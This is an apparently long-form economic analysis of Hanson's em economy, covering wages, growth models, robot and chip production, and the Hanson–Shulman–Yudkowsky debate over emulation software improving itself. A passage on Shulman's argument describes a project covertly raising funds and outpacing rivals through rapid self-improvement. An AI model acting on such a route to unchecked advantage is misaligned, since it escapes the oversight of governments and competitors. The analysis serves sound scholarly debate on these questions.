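human wage = a(b) × earnings of one unit of hardware

Hardware earnings fall with the price of computers. But a(b) rises as the border moves into jobs where people have a larger advantage, and this rise can more than offset the fall.

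The average wage is proportional to output per person multiplied by the fraction of jobs left to humans, 1 − b. When automation spreads from 10 to 15 per cent of jobs, that fraction falls by only about 6 per cent, so modest economic growth is enough to raise wages. But when automation spreads from 90 to 95 per cent, the fraction halves. People crowd into the remaining jobs, and wages fall unless output per person at least doubles in the meantime.

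Wages can therefore rise for decades before collapsing, and the rise gives little warning of the collapse. The one exception Hanson allows is that wages can keep rising if people's advantage in the last jobs has no upper limit and rises steeply enough.

The change could be quick. Hanson supposes that people's advantage is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way along the line as in the job a quarter of the way along. Computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows by an average of 22 per cent a year. Machines then go from doing 25 per cent of jobs to 75 per cent in four years. During that time the advantage triples but the price of computing falls to a quarter of its starting level, so wages fall by about 25 per cent, while output per person more than doubles. If output per person grew at only 2 per cent a year, the change would take about six years.

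### Prices from outside, machines that last and instant production

The model assumes that demand does not affect the price of computers. Recent experience partly supports this. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025, and performance per dollar kept improving. But in 2026 demand began to push prices up. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports increases on AI servers shipped from early 2027, after a surge in the cost of memory chips. Nvidia also keeps about 75 per cent of its sales revenue after production costs, because supply cannot meet demand.

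An em economy would put far more strain on suppliers. In Hanson's main example, the stock of computers more than doubles every year, indefinitely. Experience would tend to lower prices, as in the learning-by-doing version, but shortages of memory, factories or raw materials would tend to raise them. A shortage lasting a year or two would only delay growth. A shortage that kept prices flat permanently would reduce growth to 4.3 per cent, as in the first row of the table.

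Sales of computing power are already growing faster than the stock of computers does in Hanson's example. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *Data Insights*. At Epoch AI's price trend, cheaper chips account for less than half of this growth, and higher spending accounts for the rest. Spending on chips cannot outgrow the economy forever, and on Hanson's steady path it grows only as fast as output. The current pace is therefore not evidence that his accelerated economy has begun.

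Leaving out depreciation matters less. If a tenth of machines failed each year, investors would require higher earnings from the rest, and the computer in the earlier example would replace the lawyer only once its price fell to about $183,000, which would take about seven more months. The long-run growth rate would not change, because a constant failure rate raises the required earnings by a constant proportion. But the economy would have to spend more of its output on replacing machines.

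Hanson's example of investor behaviour implies an interest rate equal to the growth rate plus a premium for impatience. If that premium is 4 per cent, his equations imply that investment takes about 28 per cent of output before machine labour and about 72 per cent after it. If owners saved less, the economy in this kind of model would reach the same eventual growth rate, but later. The formula compares two steady growth paths and does not show when the economy would reach the second.

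Hanson's assumption that new capital appears instantly is the least realistic of the three. If it were true, a rise in computer rents would immediately bring new computers into use and push rents back down. But according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of a one-year rental of Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most observers had expected it to fall as newer chips arrived. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

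Sing Tao Daily, a Chinese-language newspaper, reported in *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) that rents for older chips rose nearly 60 per cent over the year to November, and mentioned tighter credit as a possible cause. The shortage may since have eased, as The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Both the shortage and the surplus are to be expected when suppliers need months or years to respond to demand. In an economy meant to double every 18 months, delays that long could themselves set the pace of growth.

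## Growth paced by how fast factories can build more machines

In the price-driven model, an em economy speeds up because computers keep getting cheaper. Hardware still sets the pace in Hanson's later account, but he puts more weight on how quickly factories can make workers and machines, whatever they cost. If a factory can produce equipment worth as much as itself within months, and some of that equipment is computers that run ems, the workforce and its tools can double together in that time.

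### When labour grows as fast as capital

A workshop with ten machinists gains little from an eleventh lathe and less from a twentieth. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. Suppose output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour. Doubling only the machines raises output by 26 per cent, but doubling both machines and workers doubles output.

In a blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson argues that economies today have to grow mainly through innovation, because factories can make machines much faster than the human workforce grows. Factories that also made workers would remove that limit. Output would then be a fixed multiple of capital, Y = AK, and economists accordingly call this the AK model. A now means yearly output per unit of capital, after the cost of materials, and K includes the computers that run ems. The economy grows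 at the rate

g = sA − δ

where s is the share of output that owners reinvest and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year.

Suppose $100 million of machines, robots and computers produces $100 million a year, so that A is 1, and 8 per cent of it wears out annually. If the owners reinvest everything, g is 0.92 and the economy doubles every nine months. If they reinvest half, g is 0.42 and doubling takes 20 months. Doubling every month requires a g of about 8.3, so even with everything reinvested, the equipment would have to produce its own value about every six weeks.

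The price-driven model kept some diminishing returns, which is why its growth stayed at 4.3 per cent when computers got no cheaper. The AK model has none, because it assumes that nothing essential is in fixed supply. Hanson accepts that land and raw materials on Earth would eventually run out, but he expects ems to have enormous room to grow first, so his model describes an early boom that lasts until some input becomes scarce.

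Hanson once thought the effect was much smaller. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, he estimated that making workers as fast as the economy needed them could double or quadruple growth rates, which alone would cut today's doubling time from 15 years to between four and eight. Later, in *The Age of Em*, he gave factory-made labour as the main reason to expect much faster growth.

### Two routes to monthly doubling

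*The Age of Em* uses a doubling time of one month and supports it with an argument from history and another from manufacturing.

The historical argument draws on past growth eras. Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 60 times faster again. Hanson adds that the eras have lasted for similar numbers of doublings. By his count in IEEE Spectrum, the hunting economy doubled nine times and the farming economy seven times, and the industrial economy had doubled ten times by 2008, so another jump looked overdue. If the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear break from trend, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. The new era would last only a year or two before something else changed.

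Hanson bases his manufacturing argument on 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. He reasons that if machines could make the other half just as fast, a printer could copy itself in a week. If the other half took ten times as long, copying would take five weeks. He concludes that today's manufacturing technology could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months. Caplan quotes the passage in his Econlib review (2016).

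Hanson later gave a looser figure. In a post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition lasting roughly a decade, sometime in the next few centuries, after which the economy may double "every few months or faster".

### How much the growth eras can support

Only two of the jumps come from human economic history, so Hanson has to measure other things to get more. His 2008 article adds an era in which animal brains grew and, before that, one in which the universe grew. His blog post replaces the universe with genomes. By his figures, genomes doubled about every half a billion years and brains about every 30 million, a jump of about 17 times, which is well below the range of 60 to 250. A jump that size would shorten today's doubling time of 15 years to about 11 months.

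The two better-documented jumps are also uncertain. The doubling time for hunters depends on a guess that about 10,000 protohumans were alive two million years ago. If there were 100,000, growth sped up about 400 times in the jump to farming, rather than 250. Recent world growth of around 3 per cent a year implies a doubling time of 23 years, rather than 15. Starting from 23 years, Hanson's usual factors give a next doubling time of one to five months.

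Hanson calls the pattern "only a weak clue" but thinks it would be foolish to ignore, which seems right. The past jumps are good evidence that the growth rate can change by a large factor and that today's rate is not a natural limit. But we cannot infer from them whether the next doubling time would be a month or a year, or whether ems would cause the jump.

A different weakness of the printer argument is that it doesn't count the whole supply chain. The half of a printer that it can print is presumably the easier half to make, and the rest includes motors and electronics. Someone also has to make the plastic, generate the electricity, put up the building and replace the machines that do all this.

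### Counting the whole supply chain

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of online posts from 2026, calculates how fast all sectors of the United States economy could grow together if machines did all the work and owners reinvested all the output. This is called the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. The calculation covers 398 sectors and uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. It also accounts for the equipment each sector needs and how fast that equipment wears out.

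Every sector's output has to cover three uses:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + new equipment for growth

Suppose the economy had a single sector, where each dollar of yearly output used up 50 cents of materials and required 60 cents' worth of equipment. If 4 cents' worth of that equipment wore out each year and had to be replaced, 46 cents would be left for new equipment. The economy would grow at a rate of 0.46 / 0.60, or about 77% a year, and double in about 11 months. This is the AK formula with everything reinvested. With 398 sectors, the same balance must hold for every product at once, and only one mix of industries allows the fastest growth.

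The result depends on how intensively factories run. The table converts the growth rates in the first post to doubling times in months. Each row adds one complication.

| | Plants run as today | Round-the-clock shifts, with normal downtime | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers replace labour | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
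| Construction and delivery take time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Owners consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Labour has surprisingly little effect on the pace of growth. At $30 an hour, a robot working almost every hour of the year does about $260,000 worth of work, so a $30,000 body pays for itself in about six weeks. But the economy cannot double that fast, because extra robots need extra factories, steel and buildings to work with. If robot bodies and computing cost ten times as much, the economy doubles in about 25 months with plants running as they do today.

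Consumption cuts growth by 40 to 50 per cent in the last row. Competition might push people to consume less. If two countries start out equal and can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the output of the second after two years.

These figures also describe an economy already reorganised for growth. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1 per cent of US output to about 17 per cent, and construction from under 5 per cent to nearly 20. The series estimates that this conversion would take several years, so the economy could reach a yearly doubling time only some time after the first ems went to work.

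The allowance for energy looks too small. Enough growth to quadruple the economy would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. The third row accounts for this by doubling the capital that mining and fuel extraction require. But *The AI Industrial Explosion* also considers replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, which would not last through a night. At projected 2030 costs, this raises the doubling time from 11 months to 18, even before construction delays.

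A later part of the series models a machine economy that can choose among production methods American industry has used since 1947. Without human workers, firms could do without most offices. They could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine designed to last 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Hanson had predicted less durable capital for the same reason. Some older methods would become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill, for example, used more workers but less machinery per ton of steel. The central estimate is that the economy would double every four to eight months.

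In theory, that estimate requires no new inventions, but nobody has tried the combination, and it relies mostly on fossil fuels. A similar calculation in the series, for an economy powered by today's solar farms, gives a fastest possible doubling time of about 17 months.

### Robots that build robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar figure by a simpler method. In an industrial explosion, growth in physical production accelerates once machines can build more machines with little human labour. US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce value equal to that capital. Forethought expects better management by AI to shorten this time by a factor of two to four, and construction delays and other costs to lengthen it. Its overall estimate is roughly a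 year or less.

A second estimate starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If investors who normally recover a factory's cost over ten years had to recover it in one, that part of the price would rise tenfold. Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years to account for this and for the cost of building quickly, then lowers it to about one year because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers. It is encouraging that the two methods agree, but both depend on rough adjustments that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

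Forethought also expects growth to accelerate, since manufacturers usually cut costs as they gain experience. It estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose robots start out doubling every year. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, they would be doubling about every three weeks after 5.6 years, when there would be about 4,000 times as many. If it halved after every doubling, they would reach the same speed in under two years, after a 16-fold increase. If it halved after every five doublings, they would take more than nine years to reach that speed and would increase about a millionfold.

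Actual robot production is still small. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate output in 2025 and its recent trend for several types of robot:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
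| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The six-month figure for humanoids is weak evidence about an industrial explosion, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Robotic arms, which already do useful factory work, are growing most slowly. That may reflect limited demand more than limited manufacturing capacity, since today's arms can do only certain jobs.

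Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production to see how fast output could grow under strong demand. American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, up from 1.25-fold before, and output of synthetic rubber, which had barely been growing, rose 4.65-fold a year. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China under favourable conditions and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and current output would support about 500,000 humanoids a year.

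If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If production reached 10 million and then doubled every year, makers would need over four more years to build 250 million robots. Running day and night, those robots could do the work of about a billion people.

These estimates assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the factories, and they largely leave out robots that help build robots. They therefore describe the start of an industrial explosion, while the input-output calculations describe its later course. An em economy would go through both stages, and the first could take several years even if the em software worked perfectly from the beginning.

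### Energy payback and smaller machines

A power station has to generate as much energy as went into building it before it can supply the energy for a copy of itself. If this payback time is T, the economy cannot grow faster than 1/T, and its doubling time cannot be shorter than 0.693 × T. The 2026 series puts T for the power sector at about 1.6 years with today's solar farms, so the economy could not double in less than 13 months.

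The series then works out how light a solar power system could be. The design is a thin plastic film that robots unroll on the ground, with two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light strongly. The film only has to last a year. With iron-air batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. When factories and construction time are included, the system could double every 16 days. Other versions of the design, with delays of up to 12 days at every link in the supply chain, give doubling times of ten days to a month.

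This is the best available physical argument for something like Hanson's monthly doubling, but it depends on new technology. No one yet makes such two-layer perovskite cells at scale. Researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, and it would have to work for a year. The result also gives a limit only for energy. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains, and any of them could hold the economy to a slower pace.

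Land would eventually run short too. Covering all the world's land with these panels would supply about 330 times as much power as people use now. That would be enough for the example in which robots come to double every three weeks after a 4,000-fold increase, if growth starts from today's small stock of robots. But if all of industry had to grow 4,000-fold first, the panels could not power it unless production came to need far less energy.

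Smaller machines might also speed up growth. A cutting tool moving at its usual speed crosses a part one-fifth as long in one-fifth of the time, so a workshop at one-fifth scale could in principle copy itself about five times as fast. This scaling holds less well for ovens and electric motors. Forethought considers much smaller machines, the size of living cells or smaller, and uses animals as a guide. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks.

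Animals show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but a rat eats food that other organisms have made, and it cannot make steel or a computer chip. Forethought responds that tiny machines could first multiply and then follow instructions to build larger ones. That may be physically possible, but nobody knows how to do it.

### Chip plants

Ems need chips to run, and chip plants are among the slowest factories to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced plants need to print the finest circuit patterns.

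Even so, Epoch AI's sales figures imply that the AI computing power sold has been doubling about every nine months, or about every 16 months excluding gains in price-performance. Chip makers probably achieved part of this growth by switching existing plants from other products to AI chips, which they can do only once. The rising price of memory chips in 2026 suggests that plants were already having trouble meeting demand.

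How much this matters depends on how much computing a worker needs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a server with eight chips that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and draws about 12 kilowatts. It also uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 operations per second would plausibly be enough to match a human brain. Since people work about 2,000 hours a year, one server could then replace about 130 workers. Replacing a billion workers would take 7.7 million servers, costing about $3.3 trillion and drawing 92 gigawatts, less than 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

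On those numbers, neither chips nor power would delay growth for long. But Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. If a mind needs 100 times as much computing, the same billion workers would need more than twice the electricity the world now generates and servers worth over $300 trillion. Ems could well be near the top of that range, because an em has to reproduce the workings of a particular brain, while other AI systems only have to perform the same tasks.

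Long construction times are a manageable obstacle at moderate growth rates. If the economy doubles every year, a plant that takes three years to build opens when the economy is eight times larger than when construction began. Investors can allow for this by starting many more plants than they currently need, which is affordable as long as chip plants remain a small part of all capital. Expanding this way is harder if one supplier cannot grow. The input-output tables could easily fail to show such a problem, because they report industry averages and do not separate the most advanced chip plants from the rest.

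### What would need new technology

If machines could do all human work, doubling times of one to two years would require little new production technology. But nobody has built an em, and no robot can yet do every manual job. Doubling in four to eight months would probably require either heavy use of fossil fuels or better solar power. Doubling every month would require new technology throughout the economy, mainly because of delays.

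Suppose a factory takes six months to build, about as fast as anyone has built a large one. Builders spend the money gradually, so on average each dollar is spent about three months before the factory starts producing. In an economy that doubles every year, equipment would then have to produce its own value about every 15 months, ignoring wear. In an economy that doubles every month, it would have to do so every five and a half days, because the economy would grow eightfold during those three months.

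No industry in the accounts comes close to that when its whole supply chain is included. Hanson expects ems to put up buildings quickly from modular parts, which would help. But cutting construction time from months to days, for steelworks and chip plants as well as offices, would be a much bigger change than copying today's factories faster.

### Is monthly doubling absurd?

Caplan called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". In his review, he wrote that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth, from zoning rules to shortages of natural resources, and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. In a rejoinder on Econlib, he put the chance of monthly doubling at no more than one in a million, even if someone invented ems, and predicted that at least 95 per cent of empirical growth economists would agree with him. A shorter assessment on Econlib rules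 out even annual doubling.

Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. He wrote that obstacles may well have delayed those eras, but people eventually overcame them. He also thought there would be a strong incentive to clear such obstacles, because the first city or nation to do so might quickly dominate the world. In another post, he wrote that Caplan seemed to accept what standard growth models imply once factories can make substitutes for workers.

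Caplan replied that the models were never designed for such a case, and that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". This is his best point. While a builder waits three months for planning permission, today's economy grows by about 1 per cent. In that time, an economy that doubles every year grows by 19 per cent, and one that doubles every month grows to eight times its size. A delay that hardly matters now would be ruinous in Hanson's economy. Rivalry between governments would give them a reason to abolish permits, but physical delays, such as waiting for concrete to set, would remain.

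Commenting on Caplan's shorter assessment, Yudkowsky asked which bottleneck could not be doubled in a year with any amount of technological progress. The input-output calculations show no such bottleneck in today's economy, except perhaps energy. They leave out politics, so Caplan could still be right that governments would hold growth below what factories allow. But he would then need to explain why every government with access to enough materials would limit growth permanently.

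Economists now usually put the objection in terms of "weak links", tasks that hold back output however well everything else is done. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, discusses a paper by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI raises output by only 4 per cent by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible some time after 2100. This argument is strong for AI that can do most jobs but not all of them, and weaker for ems, which by assumption can do any job a person can once they have suitable bodies. The weak links left in an em economy would be physical and political.

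## Whether cheaper emulation software breaks the hardware limit

In the growth models so far, each em needs a fixed amount of computation, so a larger workforce needs more computers. But if better software let engineers run the same mind on a thousandth of the hardware, existing computers could run a thousand times as many workers.

*Effective compute* is the quantity of hardware multiplied by software efficiency, the useful mental work that each unit of hardware yields. A thousandfold gain in efficiency is about ten doublings, which cheaper hardware would take 20 years to match at the pace Hanson assumed for computer prices. The efficiency gain would cut the cost of running the contract lawyer from $10,000 a year to $10.

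A single gain in the efficiency of emulation software raises output once without changing the later growth rate, but steady gains would raise the growth rate too. If the computation needed per mind halved every year in Hanson's main example, the economy would grow at a continuous rate of 120 per cent a year instead of 45, and double about every seven months. In November 2008, Hanson, Shulman and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias how quickly such gains could come and whether one project could keep them to itself.

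### From the first em to a cheap one

On 22 November, Hanson described how he expected companies to develop ems. Exclusive rights to an em that cost less than most human workers would be worth trillions of dollars. Once a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, but eventually one would produce an em that was clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson could think of few ways to emulate a brain, so he expected rivals to follow similar paths close behind. He found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

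The first em might be far too expensive to employ. In that day's discussion, the economist James Miller imagined one that ran on billions of dollars of hardware and thought at a tenth of human speed. The leader would therefore have to cut costs. Hanson expected engineers to try many shortcuts, checking each time that the em stayed sane. He thought they would easily find "several orders of magnitude" of savings at first, mostly through many small improvements, but that further savings would quickly become hard to find.

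Sales would begin once an em cost much less than a human worker in some profession. Regulators and customers might then need months or years to accept the product. Hanson thought one team might build the first working em, another might be the first to sell one, and a third might be the first to make ems really cheap. Success would depend not only on the main technical insights but also on thousands of small details and on relations with suppliers and regulators. He expected the economy to settle into a new, faster growth rate, as it had after the arrival of farming and industry.

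### Engineers who improve the software they run on

Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, replied the same day that emulation engineers are skilled workers too. Once an em costs less to run than an engineer earns, the project will copy its own engineers, who already know the design, instead of hiring outsiders. If it needs expertise in a new field, it can run one copy at high speed until that copy has learned the field, then duplicate it many times. From then on, the supply of computers limits the project rather than the supply of experts.

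Up to that point, a few thousand people would have made all the progress. Shulman argued that their progress must have been reasonably fast, or ems would never have become cheap enough to employ. Many millions of copies could then take over the work. A government could supply the hardware by handing over a large share of the country's server farms. A private firm could raise the money for hardware by selling music, games and books online without revealing who had made them, or by secretly approaching a few dozen billionaires and chief executives.

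Shulman's model of what happens next has three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving the design of ems. The hardware available to the project is h, and e is the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research accumulates at the rate

ds/dt = h · e(s)

If a project has 1,000 units of hardware and each runs ten researchers, it adds 10,000 researcher-years to s every year. That research makes the software more efficient, so e rises and the same hardware runs more researchers. Shulman treats h as fixed in the short run, so any acceleration comes from software alone.

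Shulman described how the model behaves without solving it, and a reader asked in the comments whether someone could explain it using equations. A simple way to do so is to assume that efficiency follows a power of accumulated research:

e = c · s^k

Here c is a constant and k measures how well research pays off. Each time accumulated research doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^k. That is a gain of 41 per cent if k is 0.5, a doubling if k is 1, and a 2.8-fold gain if k is 1.5. Starting from a stock of s₀, the solution is

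s = s₀ · exp(h·c·t) if k = 1

s = [s₀^(1−k) + (1−k)·h·c·t]^(1/(1−k)) otherwise

When k is below 1, research keeps accumulating, but its growth rate falls. When k is exactly 1, accumulated research doubles at regular intervals. When k is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The expression in square brackets then shrinks to zero, and s becomes infinite in a finite time.

Suppose a project has accumulated 10,000 researcher-years of work and can now run 10,000 em researchers. At this starting pace, it would match its entire past effort in one year. The table shows how many researchers its hardware can run later, as a multiple of the starting number.

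| k | After 1 year | After 18 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 64 | infinite |

Every mind needs some minimum amount of computation, so k must fall towards zero as the software approaches that minimum. Hanson forecast easy gains followed by hard ones, which means that k starts high and then drops. In these terms, he and Shulman disagreed about how long k stays high and how much the project can gain before k drops.

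### What extra hardware does to the loop

Shulman wrote that steady doubling requires e to be "a very specific function of s", and a different function for each value of h. He argued that self-improvement would become very slow with much less hardware, and that ten times more hardware would produce "an immediate explosion of improvement in software".

Under the power law, this is only partly right. Steady doubling does need a specific function, because k must be exactly 1, but if k is 1, efficiency doubles steadily with any amount of hardware. In the example, efficiency doubles every 8.3 months, and ten times the hardware shortens that to 25 days. With k at 0.5, ten times the hardware lets the project double its efficiency in 73 days instead of two years, but progress then slows down as it would have with less hardware. More hardware speeds up the whole process without changing k, so it cannot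 turn diminishing returns into an explosion.

Shulman's claim makes more sense if he meant doubling at a particular rate, since the value of c needed for that does depend on h. The rate also matters because rivals, regulators and factories operate in calendar time. If a project doubles its efficiency every 25 days, it can become a thousand times as efficient in about eight months, before a competitor a year behind has a working em. An outside observer might reasonably call that an explosion, even though it counts as steady growth under the equation.

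The power law also shows when hardware would still set the pace. If k is below 1 and the project's stock of computers grows at a steady rate n, accumulated research settles at a growth rate of n/(1−k) and software efficiency at k·n/(1−k). If k is 0.5, efficiency eventually grows as fast as the hardware, so effective compute grows twice as fast as the number of machines. If k is between 0.5 and 1, software improves faster than the hardware grows, but its pace still depends on how fast factories add computers. Efficiency could keep up its growth rate on a fixed stock of computers only if k were 1 or above, and only until the savings were used up. Researchers have since tried to measure such returns for ordinary AI software, but there were no data for ems in 2008 and there are still none.

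### A million copies against a thousand engineers

Shulman's equation also assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Suppose that 1,000 engineers take ten years, or 10,000 researcher-years, to make an em that costs less than a human engineer. The project then starts a million copies at human speed, which would cost $10 billion a year at $10,000 each.

If progress is proportional to headcount, the copies match the whole earlier effort in just under four days. If progress is proportional to the square root of headcount, a workforce 1,000 times larger makes progress only about 32 times faster and needs about four months to match the earlier effort. That gives a government or a competitor some time to react.

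The square root also makes a runaway less likely. If s now measures progress instead of researcher-years, the equation becomes ds/dt = (h·e)^0.5. Progress then accelerates towards infinity only if k is above 2, rather than above 1 as before. Ten times as much hardware makes the process about 3.2 times as fast.

However, a project with enough hardware for a million copies could instead run fewer copies faster. Over a wide range of speeds, the hardware an emulation needs is proportional to its speed, so the same machines could run 1,000 engineers at 1,000 times human speed. This team would be no more crowded than the original one, and it would live through ten years in under four days. Shulman raised a similar possibility when he asked Hanson what someone could achieve by studying for a hundred years in eight hours and then splitting into a million copies running at a thousand times human speed.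 In a month, those copies would do about 83 million researcher-years of work.

Most experiments on emulation software would consist of running a modified em to see whether it stays sane. Because these tests run on computers, they can be sped up along with the engineers, who would gain little from their own speed if they had to wait for results. At 1,000 times human speed, a month of an em's life would take 43 minutes. The tests would use hardware that could otherwise run engineers, so a project would have to divide its computers between the two. Testing for slow problems, such as a personality that deteriorates over decades, would take longer, but each decade would still take less than four days.

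### Hanson's case for diminishing returns

Hanson discussed returns to research again in a 2016 post on his blog, replying to readers who thought that ems would invent ordinary, non-emulated AI so quickly that the em era would last only hours. They reasoned that a million ems, each 100 times as good as an average researcher and running a million times faster, would work 100 billion times as fast as the thousand or so people in the field, and so finish three centuries of work in a tenth of a second.

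Hanson wrote that measurements of how research progress varies with the number of researchers look "more like a square root dependence". He argued that if progress rose in proportion to the number of formal researchers, the world would be vastly underinvesting in them, and countries that spent more on research should grow much faster. Studies find that research spending has at most a modest effect on growth. He thought that most innovation comes from outside formal research, and that advances in one field depend on advances in others. He concluded that doubling the number of researchers, or their speed, would not come close to doubling useful innovation.

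The comparison between countries is weak evidence about a single project, because discoveries cross borders and a country can grow by using research that others funded. The square-root measurements are more relevant, but they concern the number of researchers, and Hanson gives less reason to think that faster researchers would suffer the same loss. Large teams lose some output because people duplicate one another's work or wait for results they need, and a small team of very fast ems would do less of both.

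The square root of his readers' proposed factor of 100 billion is still a speed-up of about 316,000, enough to do three centuries of work in a little over eight hours. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* notes the same feature in a standard growth model by the economist Chad Jones. The model sets no hard limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so a sudden large surge in researchers brings very fast progress even under a square-root rule. The speaker thinks this leads people astray. If some discoveries have to wait for others, as Sandberg suggested about computer science, there must be a point beyond which extra researchers add almost nothing.

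Hanson's best reply in that post is that an em running at a million times human speed costs at least a million times as much as one running at human speed, so a million of these fast ems would use at least as many computers as a trillion ems at human speed. An economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could spend that much on one field. The same fast researchers could also work on every other field not held up by slow physical processes, so the whole economy would speed up too. He expected that inspecting and experimenting on emulated brains would give AI research in particular a gain of less than a factor of two.

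This limits how much research the whole em economy could do, but it matters less for Shulman's scenario. That scenario requires only enough hardware to run a few million engineers, all working on making emulation software more efficient so that more ems could run on the same machines.

### Cheaper minds or better ones

Yudkowsky doubted that engineers could find Hanson's easy savings while knowing so little about the mind. He wrote that claiming they could make an emulated bird several orders of magnitude more efficient without understanding how it worked went much further than claiming they could emulate the bird. He also argued that any technology able to cut the cost of an em a thousandfold without driving it insane would be powerful enough to upgrade the em. If so, Hanson could not assume both large savings and ems that still think much as people do.

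Hanson answered that the savings were relative to a first em that would probably be far more detailed than necessary. Engineers who do not know which details matter will include as many as they can and remove the unnecessary ones later. They can test whether the shape of some protein matters by deleting it from the model and talking to the em. This requires a good test of sanity but not a theory of intelligence.

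This is a good answer for the early savings. Nobody knows how large they would be, but Carlsmith's estimates of the computation a brain needs span four orders of magnitude, so a cautious first design could use far more computation than necessary.

But engineers who remove details also learn what the remaining ones do. After thousands of such experiments, they would know in fair detail which changes harm a mind, which leave it alone and, occasionally, which improve it. Hanson himself later assumed that engineers would find 1,000 useful tweaks to em minds. Yudkowsky's objection therefore becomes stronger as the hardware savings grow. Trimming an overly detailed model by a factor of ten may need no insight, but rewriting memory to work on a thousandth of the hardware probably would. Progress would then depend again on understanding the mind, so hardware would no longer be the only limit.

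Shulman's equation includes the number of researchers but not differences in their ability. If research also produced upgrades that made each researcher better at research, the effective value of k would be higher than the hardware savings alone suggest.

### Can one project pull ahead?

If software improves this quickly, a lead of a few months could be a large advantage. In the earlier example, a million copies working for one year would make 100 times as much progress as the original ten-year effort if progress were proportional to headcount, and about three times as much under the square-root rule. Hanson's estimate that rivals would be at most about a year apart therefore does not rule out the leader getting far ahead.

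Hanson did not dispute that a leader would become rich. He said Shulman's argument rested on "a basic economic confusion", because being good at making ems does not make a firm good at making *cheaper* ems, and anyone with money can pay for research. When Yudkowsky replied that whoever had the cheapest ems would get the cheapest research, Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost.

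He meant that the real cost of using something is what the owner could have earned from it elsewhere. Suppose an em engineer costs $10,000 a year to run and human engineers earn $100,000. If the leader uses the em for its own research, it spends a tenth of what its rivals pay, but it also gives up as much as $100,000 a year in rent from another firm. Hanson added that if buying from oneself at cost were such an advantage, firms would join large cooperatives to do it, and conglomerates would not so often be less efficient than separate companies.

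The argument is sound if the leader can rent out as many ems as it likes at the going wage. Hanson's account of the early market suggests it could not. He expected regulators and customers to take months or years to accept ems, and during that time the leader would give up little or no income by using its ems in-house. Renting out millions of engineers would also push down their wage, and selling access might help rivals discover how the ems work. As long as any of these conditions holds, the leader's real cost is about $10,000 for work that costs its rivals $100,000.

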